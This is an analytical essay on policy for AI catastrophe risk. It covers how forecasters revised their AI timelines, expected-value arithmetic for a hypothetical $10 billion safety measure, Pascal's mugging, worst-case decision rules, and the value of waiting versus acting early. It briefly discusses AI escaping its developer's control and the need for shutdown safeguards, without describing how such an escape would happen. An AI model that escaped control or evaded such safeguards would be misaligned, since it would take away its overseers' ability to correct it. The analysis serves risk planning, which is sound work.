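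*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that AI had progressed at roughly 65 percent of the speed that the AI 2027 scenario predicted for 2025. AI companies' revenue was slightly ahead of the predictions, while SWE-bench scores and the estimated help AI gave researchers were behind. The result depended on the grading method, and averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave 75 percent. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete had grown at 1.04 times the rate in the forecasters' model, but at only 0.66 times the rate of the curve in their published graph, which contained an error.

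The dates moved the other way in April 2026, when *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They had concluded that the length of task AI could manage was doubling about every four months rather than every five and a half. Kokotajlo was also impressed by a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, and lowered the task length he thought an automated coder would need to handle from three years to one. This second change was a judgement rather than a measurement, and at one doubling every four months it alone brings the date forward by about six months.

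By August, Lifland and colleagues judged that events were moving at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's speed, and Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder had moved to November 2027. The forecast for the superhuman AI researcher then moved earlier, to 2027, because of METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up. In November, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028, again assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown.

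Their post supports this with several methods. Extending recent trends gives dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, and their full model gives a median of February 2027 when they keep only the runs that match METR's figures. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR's assessment of one company influenced the forecast more than anything else. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times, and it guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80 percent of the recent acceleration. If the true speed-up were 1.3 times, that share would mean AI was speeding up progress by a factor of only about 1.2, instead of the 1.7 that surprised the group.

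Over nineteen months, Kokotajlo's dates moved about two years later and then most of the way back. A forecaster who pays attention to evidence should revise in both directions, and one whose revisions always go the same way is probably reacting too slowly. But if a careful group can move its dates by more than a year within a few months, a planner shouldn't put much weight on any single update.

### Sceptics who accept the record

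Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, had argued publicly for timelines of several decades, though he didn't expect benchmarks to stall. Epoch AI describes his disagreement with Lifland as largely about what the benchmarks mean. Someone can expect scores to rise as fast as Lifland does and still think they are weak evidence of AI's ability to replace human workers. The table mostly records scores, so it can't settle the dispute. Revenue is better evidence because customers pay for useful work, and the three companies' revenue grew almost fivefold in 2025. That growth counts somewhat against Erdil's position, although people pay for tools that help workers as well as tools that replace them.

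Epoch AI also found that forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate on the 2025 questions as those who expected it later. Similarly, in the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with the size of the long-term risks they predicted. So neither side can yet cite a better short-term record as proof that its long-term view is better.

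Other cautious observers have made concessions. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, published on 22 November 2026, the philosopher Dan Williams defends what he calls responsible scepticism (Williams, 2026). He doubts that AI will soon improve itself at great speed, become far more capable than people at nearly everything, and transform the world shortly afterwards. He argues that extraordinary events are rare and require extraordinary evidence, and points out that electricity and the internet took decades to change how people live. But he accepts that the people he affectionately calls crazy have forecast AI capabilities better than many of their critics. He writes that none of the sceptical arguments he knows is decisive, and that the best of them dispute the speed and scale of the change but not its direction.

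That is a much narrower claim than "far away". A sceptic who thinks transformation will take fifteen years, rather than the three that enthusiasts predict, still expects it within the working lives of most current policymakers. Because Williams allows that the enthusiasts may be right, he thinks that possibility should weigh heavily on collective decisions.

### What "far away" is worth

A specialist's statement that an AI capability is decades away deserves little weight when it rests only on how hard the problem looks today. Researchers and the Clay Institute's president made such statements about mathematics in the two years before the first solution. A statement deserves more weight when it concerns the economy, or when it comes with a reason for delay that still applies, such as the need to test a driverless car on millions of miles of real roads. In either case, a planner should ask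 the specialist how likely the capability is to arrive within two, five and ten years, as well as for a median arrival date.

It also helps to ask beforehand what would change the specialist's mind. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues in computer science would have named AI solving the Clay problems as a sign that it was time to panic. He complains that some people now deny having doubted that AI could do this and name a new achievement to wait for. Changing a test isn't always dishonest, since chess turned out to be a poor one, but if the test changes after every result, the prediction can never be shown to be wrong.

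The opposite inference, that AI will beat the next forecast because it beat the last ten, is also weak. Suppose a planner thinks forecasters are equally likely to be unbiased, with half of their wrong forecasts too slow, or biased, with 90 percent too slow. Their next wrong forecast then has a 70 percent chance of being too slow. Ten independent errors, all from forecasts that were too slow, would raise that chance to 90 percent. If a single unexpected trend caused all ten, they count as roughly one error, and the chance rises only to 76 percent.

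Forecasters also learn from their errors. Todd says that he had corrected his two mistakes by the end of 2025 and has done better since. His current forecast most likely to be wrong, $225 billion of revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026, may be too high. In the panel's June 2026 round, the Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks, with 80 percent success, by 2028. The experts' median was 2030 and the public's 2037. The superforecasters had given the slowest forecasts of AI progress in 2022, but on this question they now expected faster progress than the experts did. In November 2026, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts were saying superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year. Adjusting forecasts like these again because past ones were too slow would count the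 same evidence twice.

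## How much weight to give a small and uncertain chance

A planner with an estimate of the risk, however rough, still has to decide how much to spend on reducing it. Governments and companies usually compare options by expected value, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability, and choose the option with the highest sum. Some critics think this method fails for an AI catastrophe because the probability is so small, and others think it fails because nobody knows the probability.

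### A $10 billion measure

Suppose a government can spend $10 billion on a measure that removes a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe. The catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, somewhat less than the world economy produces in a year. If the risk is 1 percent, the measure lowers it to 0.9 percent, and that reduction is worth $100 billion (0.1 percent of $100 trillion). The measure breaks even when

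risk × 1/10 × $100 trillion = $10 billion

which happens at a risk of 0.1 percent.

| Risk of catastrophe | Expected loss avoided | Gain after paying $10 billion | Chance that the measure prevents a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $1 billion | −$9 billion | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.1% | $10 billion | 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1% | $100 billion | $90 billion | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | $1 trillion | $990 billion | 1 in 100 |

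The right choice changes only once across a thousandfold range of risk, so people who disagree about the risk can still agree on whether to buy the measure. A planner who finds all four rows equally believable should use their average, about 2.8 percent, and buy the measure. The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, whose medians for 2100 were 2 and 10 percent, would clearly buy it. The sceptics in the institute's 2023 collaboration, at 0.12 percent, would only just buy it, and Yann LeCun, at below 0.01 percent, would refuse.

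Those forecasts were about mass death or extinction, though, and $100 trillion is a low estimate of the loss from either. If the catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, and a regulator valued each life at $1 million, the loss would be $800 trillion and the measure would break even at a risk of one in 8,000. If a government counted only its own citizens' losses, the break-even risk would be higher. For a country with a quarter of the world economy and a quarter of the $100 trillion loss, it would be 0.4 percent.

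The calculation also assumes that the measure removes a tenth of the risk, which may be harder to estimate than the risk itself. If it removed only a hundredth, it would break even at a risk of 1 percent. A measure can also pass a cost-benefit test easily and still not be the best use of the money. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) cites an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that one malaria charity prevents a young child's death for every $3,710 it receives. At that price, $10 billion would prevent 2.7 million deaths, although no charity could spend that much so effectively. If the AI measure removes a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe that would kill 800 million people, it saves more lives on average than the charity would only if that risk is above 3.4 percent.

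*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to decisions where safety is critical and uncertainty is high, partly because it struggles with harms that nobody can price. Some AI companies still weigh costs and benefits. Meta pairs its risk assessments with benefit assessments, and Anthropic weighs costs and benefits when it sets standards for releasing models. The paper's objection is a good reason to distrust any single answer, but a weaker reason to skip the calculation, which at least shows planners which assumption the decision depends on.

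### Price's lower bar

In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price says he thinks public debate about AI ignores a basic rule of safety. Under this rule, the more damage a possible failure would do, the smaller its probability has to be before anyone can disregard it. He meant the title as a slogan that scientists and journalists could remember as easily as "correlation is not causation". He wrote the piece after an editorial in *Nature* dismissed talk of existential risk from AI as fearmongering.

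Expected value leads to the same rule, because a loss ten times as large makes the break-even risk ten times smaller. Price adds a claim about the burden of proof. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. In each case, the side whose mistake would do more harm has more to prove. Price concludes that anyone who wants to set aside the risk of an AI catastrophe must show not just that they are probably right, but that their chance of being wrong is small enough for a mistake that could kill eight billion people.

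He takes the standard from commercial aviation, which has about 100,000 flights a day and, he assumes, three serious accidents a year, roughly one for every ten million flights. He calls this a very crude upper bound on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species. Almost all published estimates of AI risk are far higher. Developers would also find it hard to demonstrate a risk this low. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that moving from everyday reliability to aviation's takes a massive increase in rigour and evidence.

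Price's case for a low bar is convincing when the question is which risks to study, because study is cheap. It is less convincing if readers use the same bar to justify a particular restriction. His example of the courts shows that the burden of proof depends on the harm from both kinds of mistake, and restricting AI wrongly would also do harm. The bar also depends on what the measure costs. With $100 trillion at stake, a $10 million research programme that removed a tenth of the risk would be worth funding if the risk were one in a million, but the $10 billion measure would be worth it only if the risk were at least one in a thousand. Someone who puts the risk at one in 2,000 can reasonably fund the research and reject the larger measure.

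### Pascal's mugging

If the probability needed to justify acting keeps falling as the stakes rise, a large enough stake seems to justify almost anything. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem in his 2007 post *Pascal's Mugging*. In it, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill 3^^^^3 people unless they are paid. The arrows are mathematical shorthand for very large numbers, and 3^^3 is already about 7.6 trillion. Adding a third arrow gives a tower of exponents (three to the power of three to the power of three, and so on) about 7.6 trillion layers high, and adding a fourth gives a vastly larger number.

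The threat is absurd, but its probability is not exactly zero. Even if the probability were a decimal point followed by millions of zeros and then a one, multiplying it by the number of victims would leave an enormous expected loss, so a person who strictly followed expected value would pay. A mugger who needs a bigger threat can add another arrow to the number of victims, which raises the stakes far faster than it makes the story less plausible. Yudkowsky, who had no solution, worried that an AI might reason this way without the common sense to dismiss the threat.

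*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) presents the problem as a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic with extra days of happy life. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will deliver at one in 10 quadrillion, so the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion days. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, which makes his expected gain 99 days, and he hands it over.

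One commenter on Yudkowsky's post replied that refusing to pay seems as likely to save the victims as paying does, in which case the two possibilities cancel, just as the imaginary risks of dropping a pencil cancel those of holding on to it. Others thought that a threat must be at least slight evidence of what the mugger will do, and that slight evidence is enough when the stake is so large. Another commenter objected that once word got around, anyone could control a person who gave in to such threats by naming a big enough number. But some versions of the problem don't involve magic or lying. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub persuades a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint by citing plausible facts about humanity's long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday action will affect it.

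### The devil's deals

The mugger's reasoning is surprisingly hard to reject without accepting something equally strange. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but works only 99.9 percent of the time. Each further swap multiplies the years by ten and the chance of working by 0.999. Every swap looks like a bargain, but after 693 of them the ticket has only about an even chance of working. After 50,000, the chance is below one in a billion trillion, so the person almost certainly dies that night.

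Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory for ranking gambles must have one of three unattractive features. It may be "reckless", which means that it ranks a tiny chance of something vast enough above a sure thing, however good the sure thing is. It may be "timid", which means that at some point no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for a tiny drop in its probability. Or it may rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C.

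Timidity can lead to implausible conclusions, even though it sounds like common sense. Suppose a raffle offers a 10 percent chance to use a rescue machine that saves 1,000 lives. An engineer can change the machine so that it saves 10,000 people in 99 cases out of 100 and 999 people in the other case. That is plainly an improvement, and so is a further change that raises the first number to 100,000 and lowers the second to 998. After a thousand such changes, the machine saves an astronomical number of people 99 times in 100 and nobody otherwise. Someone who is timid about lives saved may have to say that this final machine is no better than the original, although every change improved it.

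Wilkinson accepts recklessness, which he calls fanaticism. In his main example, a donor with $2,000 can either save one person from malaria for certain or fund research with perhaps a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. He admits that his own intuition favours the malaria charity, but he argues that the alternatives to fanaticism are worse. For instance, people who reject fanaticism must let their ranking of options depend on remote events that those options can't affect, such as what happened in ancient Egypt. He also gives evidence that people have poor intuitions about small chances. In one study, jurors were just as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a one in 100 chance of a false match as with a one in a million chance.

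That evidence counts against both sides, because our sense that each of the devil's swaps is worth making is also an intuition about small chances. Fanaticism also has consequences that are hard to limit. Barrett points out in *In Defence of Moderation* that nobody can be completely sure that infinite value is impossible, so a fanatic should in practice spend their whole life chasing minute chances of it.

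Bradley Monton takes the opposite view in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*. He argues that in some situations, people who always maximise expected utility will very probably end up needlessly "poor and on death's door", and that they should treat very small probabilities as zero whatever is at stake. But it is hard to decide what counts as very small. The philosopher Petra Kosonen lists some proposed thresholds in the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*. In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Buffon chose one in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, and Condorcet chose one in 144,768. Monton's own figure is one in 2 quadrillion.

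Any threshold for ignoring small probabilities can give absurd results if people divide the possibilities finely enough. Kosonen gives the example of a disaster between 1 and 2 p.m. on 4 January 2055. The probability is tiny for that hour and for every other hour, but a planner who ignored each hour would ignore the whole century's risk. The same mistake would harm airline passengers. By Price's figures, the chance of an accident on any one flight is far below Buffon's threshold, but ignoring it on every flight would mean ignoring three accidents a year.

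### Whether AI risk is a tiny probability

The dispute matters for AI only if the probabilities are very low, and most published estimates are higher. The superforecasters' 0.38 percent for extinction by 2100 is about one chance in 260, and the sceptics' 0.12 percent is about one in 830. Both are well above every threshold on Kosonen's list. A few forecasts are lower, including LeCun's, which is below Buffon's threshold, and the lowest answers in the 2022 tournament, which are around one in a million and below Condorcet's threshold too. All of these are at least about two billion times Monton's figure. Price makes the same reply to people who compare concern about AI to Pascal's mugging. Yudkowsky has said that he meant the mugging as an example of a fallacy, and that people worried about existential risk shouldn't argue from low probabilities of large impacts.

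But one person may not be able to do much about a large risk. In the $10 billion example, if the risk is 1 percent, the measure has a one in 1,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe. Someone who contributes $1,000 towards it has, in proportion, a one in 10 billion chance of making the difference, which Buffon and Condorcet would consider too small to justify the contribution.

Kosonen thinks this is the best argument from tiny probabilities, but she doesn't think it succeeds. She imagines an asteroid heading for Earth and many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of hitting it. If enough of them fire, the asteroid will probably miss us, but if every operator ignores tiny chances, none will fire. A sensible rule therefore has to account for what everyone can achieve together. This difficulty hardly arises for a government buying the whole measure. Its chance of making the difference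 falls below Buffon's threshold only if the risk is under 0.1 percent, and at that level the measure fails the ordinary cost-benefit test anyway.

Even a tiny probability can dominate a decision if the stakes are large enough. If a planner counts a billion trillion possible future people, a one in a trillion reduction in the risk of extinction saves a billion lives on average, which could outweigh almost everything else the government does. A planner can avoid settling the dispute between Wilkinson and Monton by counting only people alive now, because at current estimates the risk to them alone justifies considerable spending.

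### Planning for the worst case

Some people think that when nobody knows the probabilities, a planner should choose without them. The statistician Abraham Wald studied the maximin rule, which picks the option whose worst possible result is least bad. A different rule, minimax regret, picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the gap between what an option achieves in some situation and what the best option would have achieved there. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that people sometimes confuse the two rules, though the rules agree only in special cases. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) presents both as rules for decisions about AI far beyond human ability.

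The $10 billion measure isn't one of those special cases. The table gives the total loss in each possible situation.

| | No catastrophe was coming | A catastrophe that the measure would prevent | A catastrophe that the measure would not prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the measure | $10 billion | $10 billion | $100.01 trillion |
| Do nothing | 0 | $100 trillion | $100 trillion |

Under maximin the government should do nothing, because the measure may fail, and the worst result would then be the catastrophe plus a wasted $10 billion. Under minimax regret it should buy the measure, because the most it could regret is $10 billion if it buys and $99.99 trillion if it does nothing. Neither answer depends on how likely a catastrophe is, so both would be the same if the chance were one in a trillion or close to 100%. Maximin would justify paying almost $100 trillion for a measure that was sure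 to work. But despite its reputation for extreme caution, it doesn't support a measure that only improves the odds, which describes nearly everything anyone has proposed for AI.

In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls the maximin rule a terrible idea for regulation in general because it is likely to make people worse off. He thinks it becomes attractive under four conditions. In two, the worst case is so likely or so bad that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would also support eliminating it. The third is a probability distribution with a "fat tail", in which extreme outcomes are more common than a bell curve would suggest. The fourth is Knight's kind of uncertainty, in which regulators can't assign probabilities at all. Even under these conditions, he warns, regulators should hesitate if removing the danger means giving up very large gains.

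In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) has some sympathy for precaution, partly because people sometimes fail to appreciate how large the expected value of a catastrophic loss is, and because politicians may delay, without good reason, measures that cost money now and help only much later. Those are reasons for doing the expected value calculation properly and acting on it, not for replacing it. He still finds Knightian uncertainty difficult, and his 2024 essay *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* opens by describing its last paragraphs as a "mildly desperate" request for help from decision theorists.

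### Unknown odds

Ignoring probabilities completely is drastic, since people usually know something about them. In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described an experiment with two urns. One holds 50 red balls and 50 black, and the other holds 100 balls in an unknown mixture of red and black. Many people would rather bet on the known urn whichever colour wins. No single estimate of the chance of drawing red from the unknown urn can explain this. Preferring the known urn when red wins implies that red has less than an even chance in the unknown one, and preferring it when black wins implies the same of black, but the two chances must add up to 100%. These people seem to dislike unknown odds as such, which economists call ambiguity aversion.

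Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler turned this attitude into a rule in 1989. The planner keeps a set of probability distributions instead of choosing one, calculates each option's expected value under every distribution in the set, and judges the option by its lowest result. Suppose the planner considers every risk from 0.01 to 10 percent credible. The lowest results come at 10 percent, where the expected loss is $10 trillion if the planner does nothing and $9.01 trillion if the planner buys the measure. The planner should therefore buy it, at any price up to $1 trillion. If the planner used the average of the four rows in the first table instead, the limit would be about $280 billion.

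In this example, the rule means acting on the highest risk in the set, so whoever decides what goes in the set largely decides the answer. Adding Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99.9 percent would raise the acceptable price tenfold, to about $10 trillion, even if the planner thought he was almost certainly wrong. A planner can first discard the least reliable estimates, at some risk of discarding the correct one, but that requires judging how believable each estimate is, and a planner who can do that already has most of what they need to take a weighted average.

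Sometimes planners can't even list the possible outcomes. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) discusses an argument by the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin, who compare a well-understood option with one that depends heavily on "unknown unknowns". If most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis of only the known risks will make the poorly understood option look better than it is. Suppose releasing a new AI system looks $50 billion better than keeping the old one, and the planner gives 5 percent weight to outcomes nobody has thought of. Keeping the old system is the better choice if those outcomes would be at least $1 trillion worse on average with the new one. The argument is reasonable, but it depends entirely on surprises being mostly bad. New technology has also brought good surprises, and a planner should have a reason to expect the bad ones to be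 larger.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Expected value can fail to give a usable answer even when a planner knows the shape of the distribution. If a danger has a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion loss, a 0.1 percent chance of a $10 trillion loss, a 0.01 percent chance of a $100 trillion loss, and so on, each step adds $10 billion to the expected loss. The total depends on where the list stops, and if it never stops the total is infinite. If each tenfold larger loss were instead a hundred times less likely, the total would never exceed about $11.1 billion.

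In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman applied reasoning of this kind to climate change. He assumed that limited data leave the distribution of possible outcomes with a fat tail, and that people's welfare falls without limit as their consumption approaches zero. His "dismal theorem" is that, under those assumptions, no sacrifice today is too great for a little more guaranteed consumption in the future. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper about the race to build artificial general intelligence, cites Weitzman in support of aggressive precaution under deep uncertainty about catastrophes.

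William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only in special circumstances. The tail has to be fat enough, and the value of a little extra consumption has to rise without limit as consumption nears zero. If consumption can't fall below some minimum, or if there is a limit on how bad losing it all would be, the expected loss is finite. He also observed that societies don't act as if such losses were infinitely bad. If they did, they would spend almost everything they had on preventing asteroid strikes and other unlikely disasters.

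Nordhaus's reply applies to AI at least as well. For people alive now, the worst loss is that everyone dies. That loss is terrible but finite, and forecasters give it probabilities, so a planner can multiply the two in the ordinary way. The theorem is relevant only if the planner treats extinction as infinitely bad. Then any reduction in the risk, however small, would justify any sacrifice, and the planner would have no grounds for refusing Pascal's mugger.

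Weitzman is still right that extreme outcomes can make up most of the expected loss. In the first table, 90 percent of the measure's expected benefit comes from the 10 percent row for the planner who finds all four risks equally believable.

### Testing a measure against many futures

Robust decision making, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed, starts from a proposed measure instead of an agreed probability. Analysts test the measure in many plausible futures, look for the conditions in which it works badly, and redesign it until it works acceptably in as many of those futures as possible. Planners often use the method for floods and climate change. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that the method's suitability for the most advanced AI is largely untested.

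The table gives a small example using the four risks from before, where the $10 billion measure may be weaker than its designers hoped or may backfire. The figures are gains in billions of dollars after paying for the measure.

| What the measure does | Risk of 0.01% | Risk of 0.1% | Risk of 1% | Risk of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes a tenth of the risk | −9 | 0 | +90 | +990 |
| Removes a hundredth of the risk | −9.9 | −9 | 0 | +90 |
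| Increases the risk by a tenth | −11 | −20 | −110 | −1,010 |

The measure produces a gain in only three of the twelve futures, but that count is a poor guide to its value because nobody has claimed that the futures are equally likely. The size of the losses is more useful. The government can lose at most the $10 billion it spent unless the measure backfires, in which case the loss can reach about $1 trillion and is largest where the danger is greatest. It would therefore be more useful for the government to study how the measure could make things worse than to argue over whether the risk is 1 or 10 percent.

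The method still depends on judgement. The analyst chooses which futures to include, and one who left out the last row would find the measure almost harmless. When two designs do well in different futures, the planner must also decide which futures matter more, which again requires rough probabilities. For AI, the method seems most useful for finding flaws in a plan before anyone commits to it.

### When the remedy does harm

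Heavy precaution could backfire. The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* distinguishes weak versions of the precautionary principle, which no reasonable person could oppose, from strong ones, which would require a fundamental change in regulation. Most people accept the weak kind when they buy a smoke alarm. But a strict rule that forbids any step that might cause harm until there is clear evidence that it is safe would block many precautions along with the technology.

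Delaying AI would lose any lives that AI would have saved in the meantime. Suppose AI could soon prevent a million deaths a year through better medicine. A one-year halt would then lose a million lives, and with eight billion people at risk, it would have to lower the chance of extinction by more than one in 8,000 to save more lives than it loses. About 60 million people die each year from all causes. Someone who thought AI would soon prevent all of those deaths should want the halt to lower the chance of extinction by at least 0.75 percentage points, which is more than the superforecasters' entire estimate of the risk. Barrett and colleagues, who examine the case for halting the development of superintelligence, count falling behind other developers as another harm of halting wrongly. They weigh this against the risk of extinction from wrongly deciding not to halt.

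Restrictions can also concentrate power. If only a few companies or one government are allowed to build advanced AI, whoever controls them may become impossible to remove. That could permanently take away most people's control over their future, which is the kind of catastrophe the restriction was supposed to prevent. Suppose a $10 billion licensing scheme has a 60 percent chance of removing a tenth of the risk and a 40 percent chance of adding a tenth by concentrating power. On average it removes a fiftieth, and the level of risk at which it breaks even rises from 0.1 percent to 0.5 percent. If the two effects were equally likely and equally large, the scheme would not be worth its cost at any level of risk.

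Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to spread through society over decades, as electricity did. They distrust probabilities of doom, and they point out that we may not know whether a policy would help or harm, let alone by how much. They mainly criticize nonproliferation, which means limiting who can get powerful AI by using export controls, licences or bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They argue that knowledge of how to build such systems is already widespread, and that governments would need ever harsher enforcement as costs fall. Nonproliferation could also leave thousands of products dependent on the same model, so that one flaw would expose them all, much as worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. And if only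 a few companies could build the best models, outside researchers would lack the access needed to study the models' safety properly.

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society resilient, meaning able to absorb shocks and limit the damage. Some of their proposals would help whatever happens with AI. These include protecting a free press, hiring technical experts into government, requiring developers to report harmful incidents, protecting whistleblowers and building early warning systems. Other proposals, including open-weight models and competition between regulators, would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing these cautiously for now, while being ready to change course.

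The proposals that would help in any case are good choices under almost every rule a planner might use. Most are cheap, so they are worth their cost even if the risk is low, and they are unlikely to backfire badly. People with very different estimates of the risk can also agree on them.

Resilience is weaker against the catastrophes that worry people most. A society can recover from a cyberattack or a market crash, but not from extinction or a permanent loss of control over its future. For such losses, nearly all the benefit has to come from prevention and early warning. The plan to change course later is also least convincing for open-weight models. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that nobody can control how far such a model spreads after its release. A government that came to regret the policy could stop new releases but could not recall the copies people already had.

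## Prepare now, hedge or wait

A planner who has decided that a measure is worth taking still has to choose when to start. A serious risk doesn't always call for immediate action. A town whose steel dam gates will last another eighty years will certainly need new ones, but if it bought them this year they would rust in a warehouse. A small risk can call for action today if the remedy takes a long time to build.

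### What waiting can buy

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out the value of waiting. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a highway around Paris that would destroy public forests. Planners who don't know what a forest will be worth to later generations often treat the average estimate as certain. Henry proved that this leads them to make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind risk.

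The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* explains why, using a forest that a government could turn into farmland. If the forest contains something precious, such as useful genetic material, keeping it is worth 320 and clearing it later is worth 140. If it doesn't, keeping it is worth 60 and clearing it later is still worth 140. Suppose the two cases are equally likely. A government that commits today to keeping the forest for ever can expect 190, the average of 320 and 60. If it waits to find out and then chooses, it can expect 230, the average of 320 and 140. Clearing the forest today therefore makes sense only if doing so is worth more than 230, but an official who compared only the two permanent choices would clear it for anything above 190.

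Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, showed that a company deciding when to build a factory faces the same calculation. Waiting has value only if people learn something from it and can still act on what they learn. For a planner worried about AI, waiting therefore has value only if the information comes before the decision is due and the delay doesn't close off any important options.

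Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, pointed out that Arrow and Fisher also assumed that information arrives by itself as time passes. Some information about AI arrives that way, including most of what a government learns from watching companies release new models. But other information comes from trying something, such as testing an emergency shutdown procedure to see whether it works, and waiting only delays it.

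The value of waiting can also be small. The OECD describes a study of forests in Costa Rica, which found that the chance to learn more justified keeping more forest but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions, such as how much the forests are worth to people in other countries.

### Which step is irreversible?

Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, explains why the value of waiting, which people often use to argue against early regulation, can also be an argument for it. A power company that installs equipment to prevent acid rain can't get its money back if the rain turns out to be harmless, so there is a reason to wait. But the rain could permanently damage a lake in the meantime, which is a reason to act early. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis ignores both effects. Which one is stronger depends on how uncertain the costs and benefits are, and on how quickly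 people will learn more.

For AI, the damage is usually harder to undo than the policy. Nobody can undo a catastrophe, while most safeguards take money or time. A licensing scheme would be an exception if it gave a few companies so much power that no later government could repeal it. But in general, clearing the forest is a better comparison for building a more powerful AI than for writing a safety rule, so Arrow and Fisher's argument supports delaying the AI at least as well as it supports delaying the rule.

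Greater uncertainty about when a catastrophe would arrive can be a reason to act sooner. Suppose the government can buy the $10 billion measure that removes a tenth of the risk of a $100 trillion catastrophe. The risk is equally likely to be 2 percent or zero, and research will reveal which in five years. If the government buys now, it gains $90 billion on average. If it waits, it has an even chance of saving the $10 billion but no protection for five years. Waiting is better only if less than 5 percent of the risk falls in those years. If the arrival date has a median of 20 years and a spread of 1 on the log scale, about 8 percent of the risk falls in the first five years, and the government should buy now. With a spread of 0.5, only 0.3 percent falls in those years, and it should wait.

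The conclusion is similar for the climate. According to *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), waiting can be best if people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and fast tipping points favour early action.

A government could also slow the technology itself. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a technology that people can scale up but never scale back. They can learn about its dangers by using it more, which risks leaving them stuck with a harmful technology, or by waiting, which delays the benefits. The paper proves that a regulator who doesn't know how a company learns gets the best worst-case result from an adaptive speed limit. This is a cap on how far the company may scale up in each period, which the regulator revises as evidence comes in. The proof assumes that the regulator can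 measure the scaling and enforce the cap, and it doesn't determine what the limit should be.

Slowing AI development helps only if someone uses the extra time well. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) considers a regulator who promises to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe and, to keep a rival from taking the lead, to delay no stage of development by more than 12 months. In the paper's main scenario, the final model would carry 57 times the permitted risk without further safety research, so researchers have to halve the risk almost six times. That takes at least 17 months, even if the company devotes all its computing power to the research. Development can last up to 30 months (18 at full speed plus the 12 allowed), so the regulator can keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes.

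Under one of Gan's policies, the company first works only on safety, then repeats its original development schedule while using spare chips for more safety research. Even under pessimistic assumptions about safety research, this leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed. Customers lose all of the company's services for two years, and 13 percent of the services' value over five years. The model's inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgements, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk, so the model is more useful for identifying what a pause would have to achieve than for predicting the results of one.

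### A safeguard that takes four years to build

Suppose a government wants a system for detecting and shutting down AI that has escaped its developer's control, and the system takes four years to build. The government's forecast for the arrival of such AI is lognormal, with a median of 20 years and a spread of 1. If work starts today, there is a 5 percent chance that the AI arrives before the safeguard is ready. If work starts in five years, the safeguard is ready in year nine, and the chance is 21 percent. The five-year delay makes the government about four times as likely to be unprepared, even though the median arrival is 20 years away.

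Information could justify the delay if it came early enough. If a safeguard takes four years to complete and clear signs will appear six years before the AI does, the government can wait for them and still finish in time. If the signs will appear only two years before the AI, a government that waits for them will finish two years too late.

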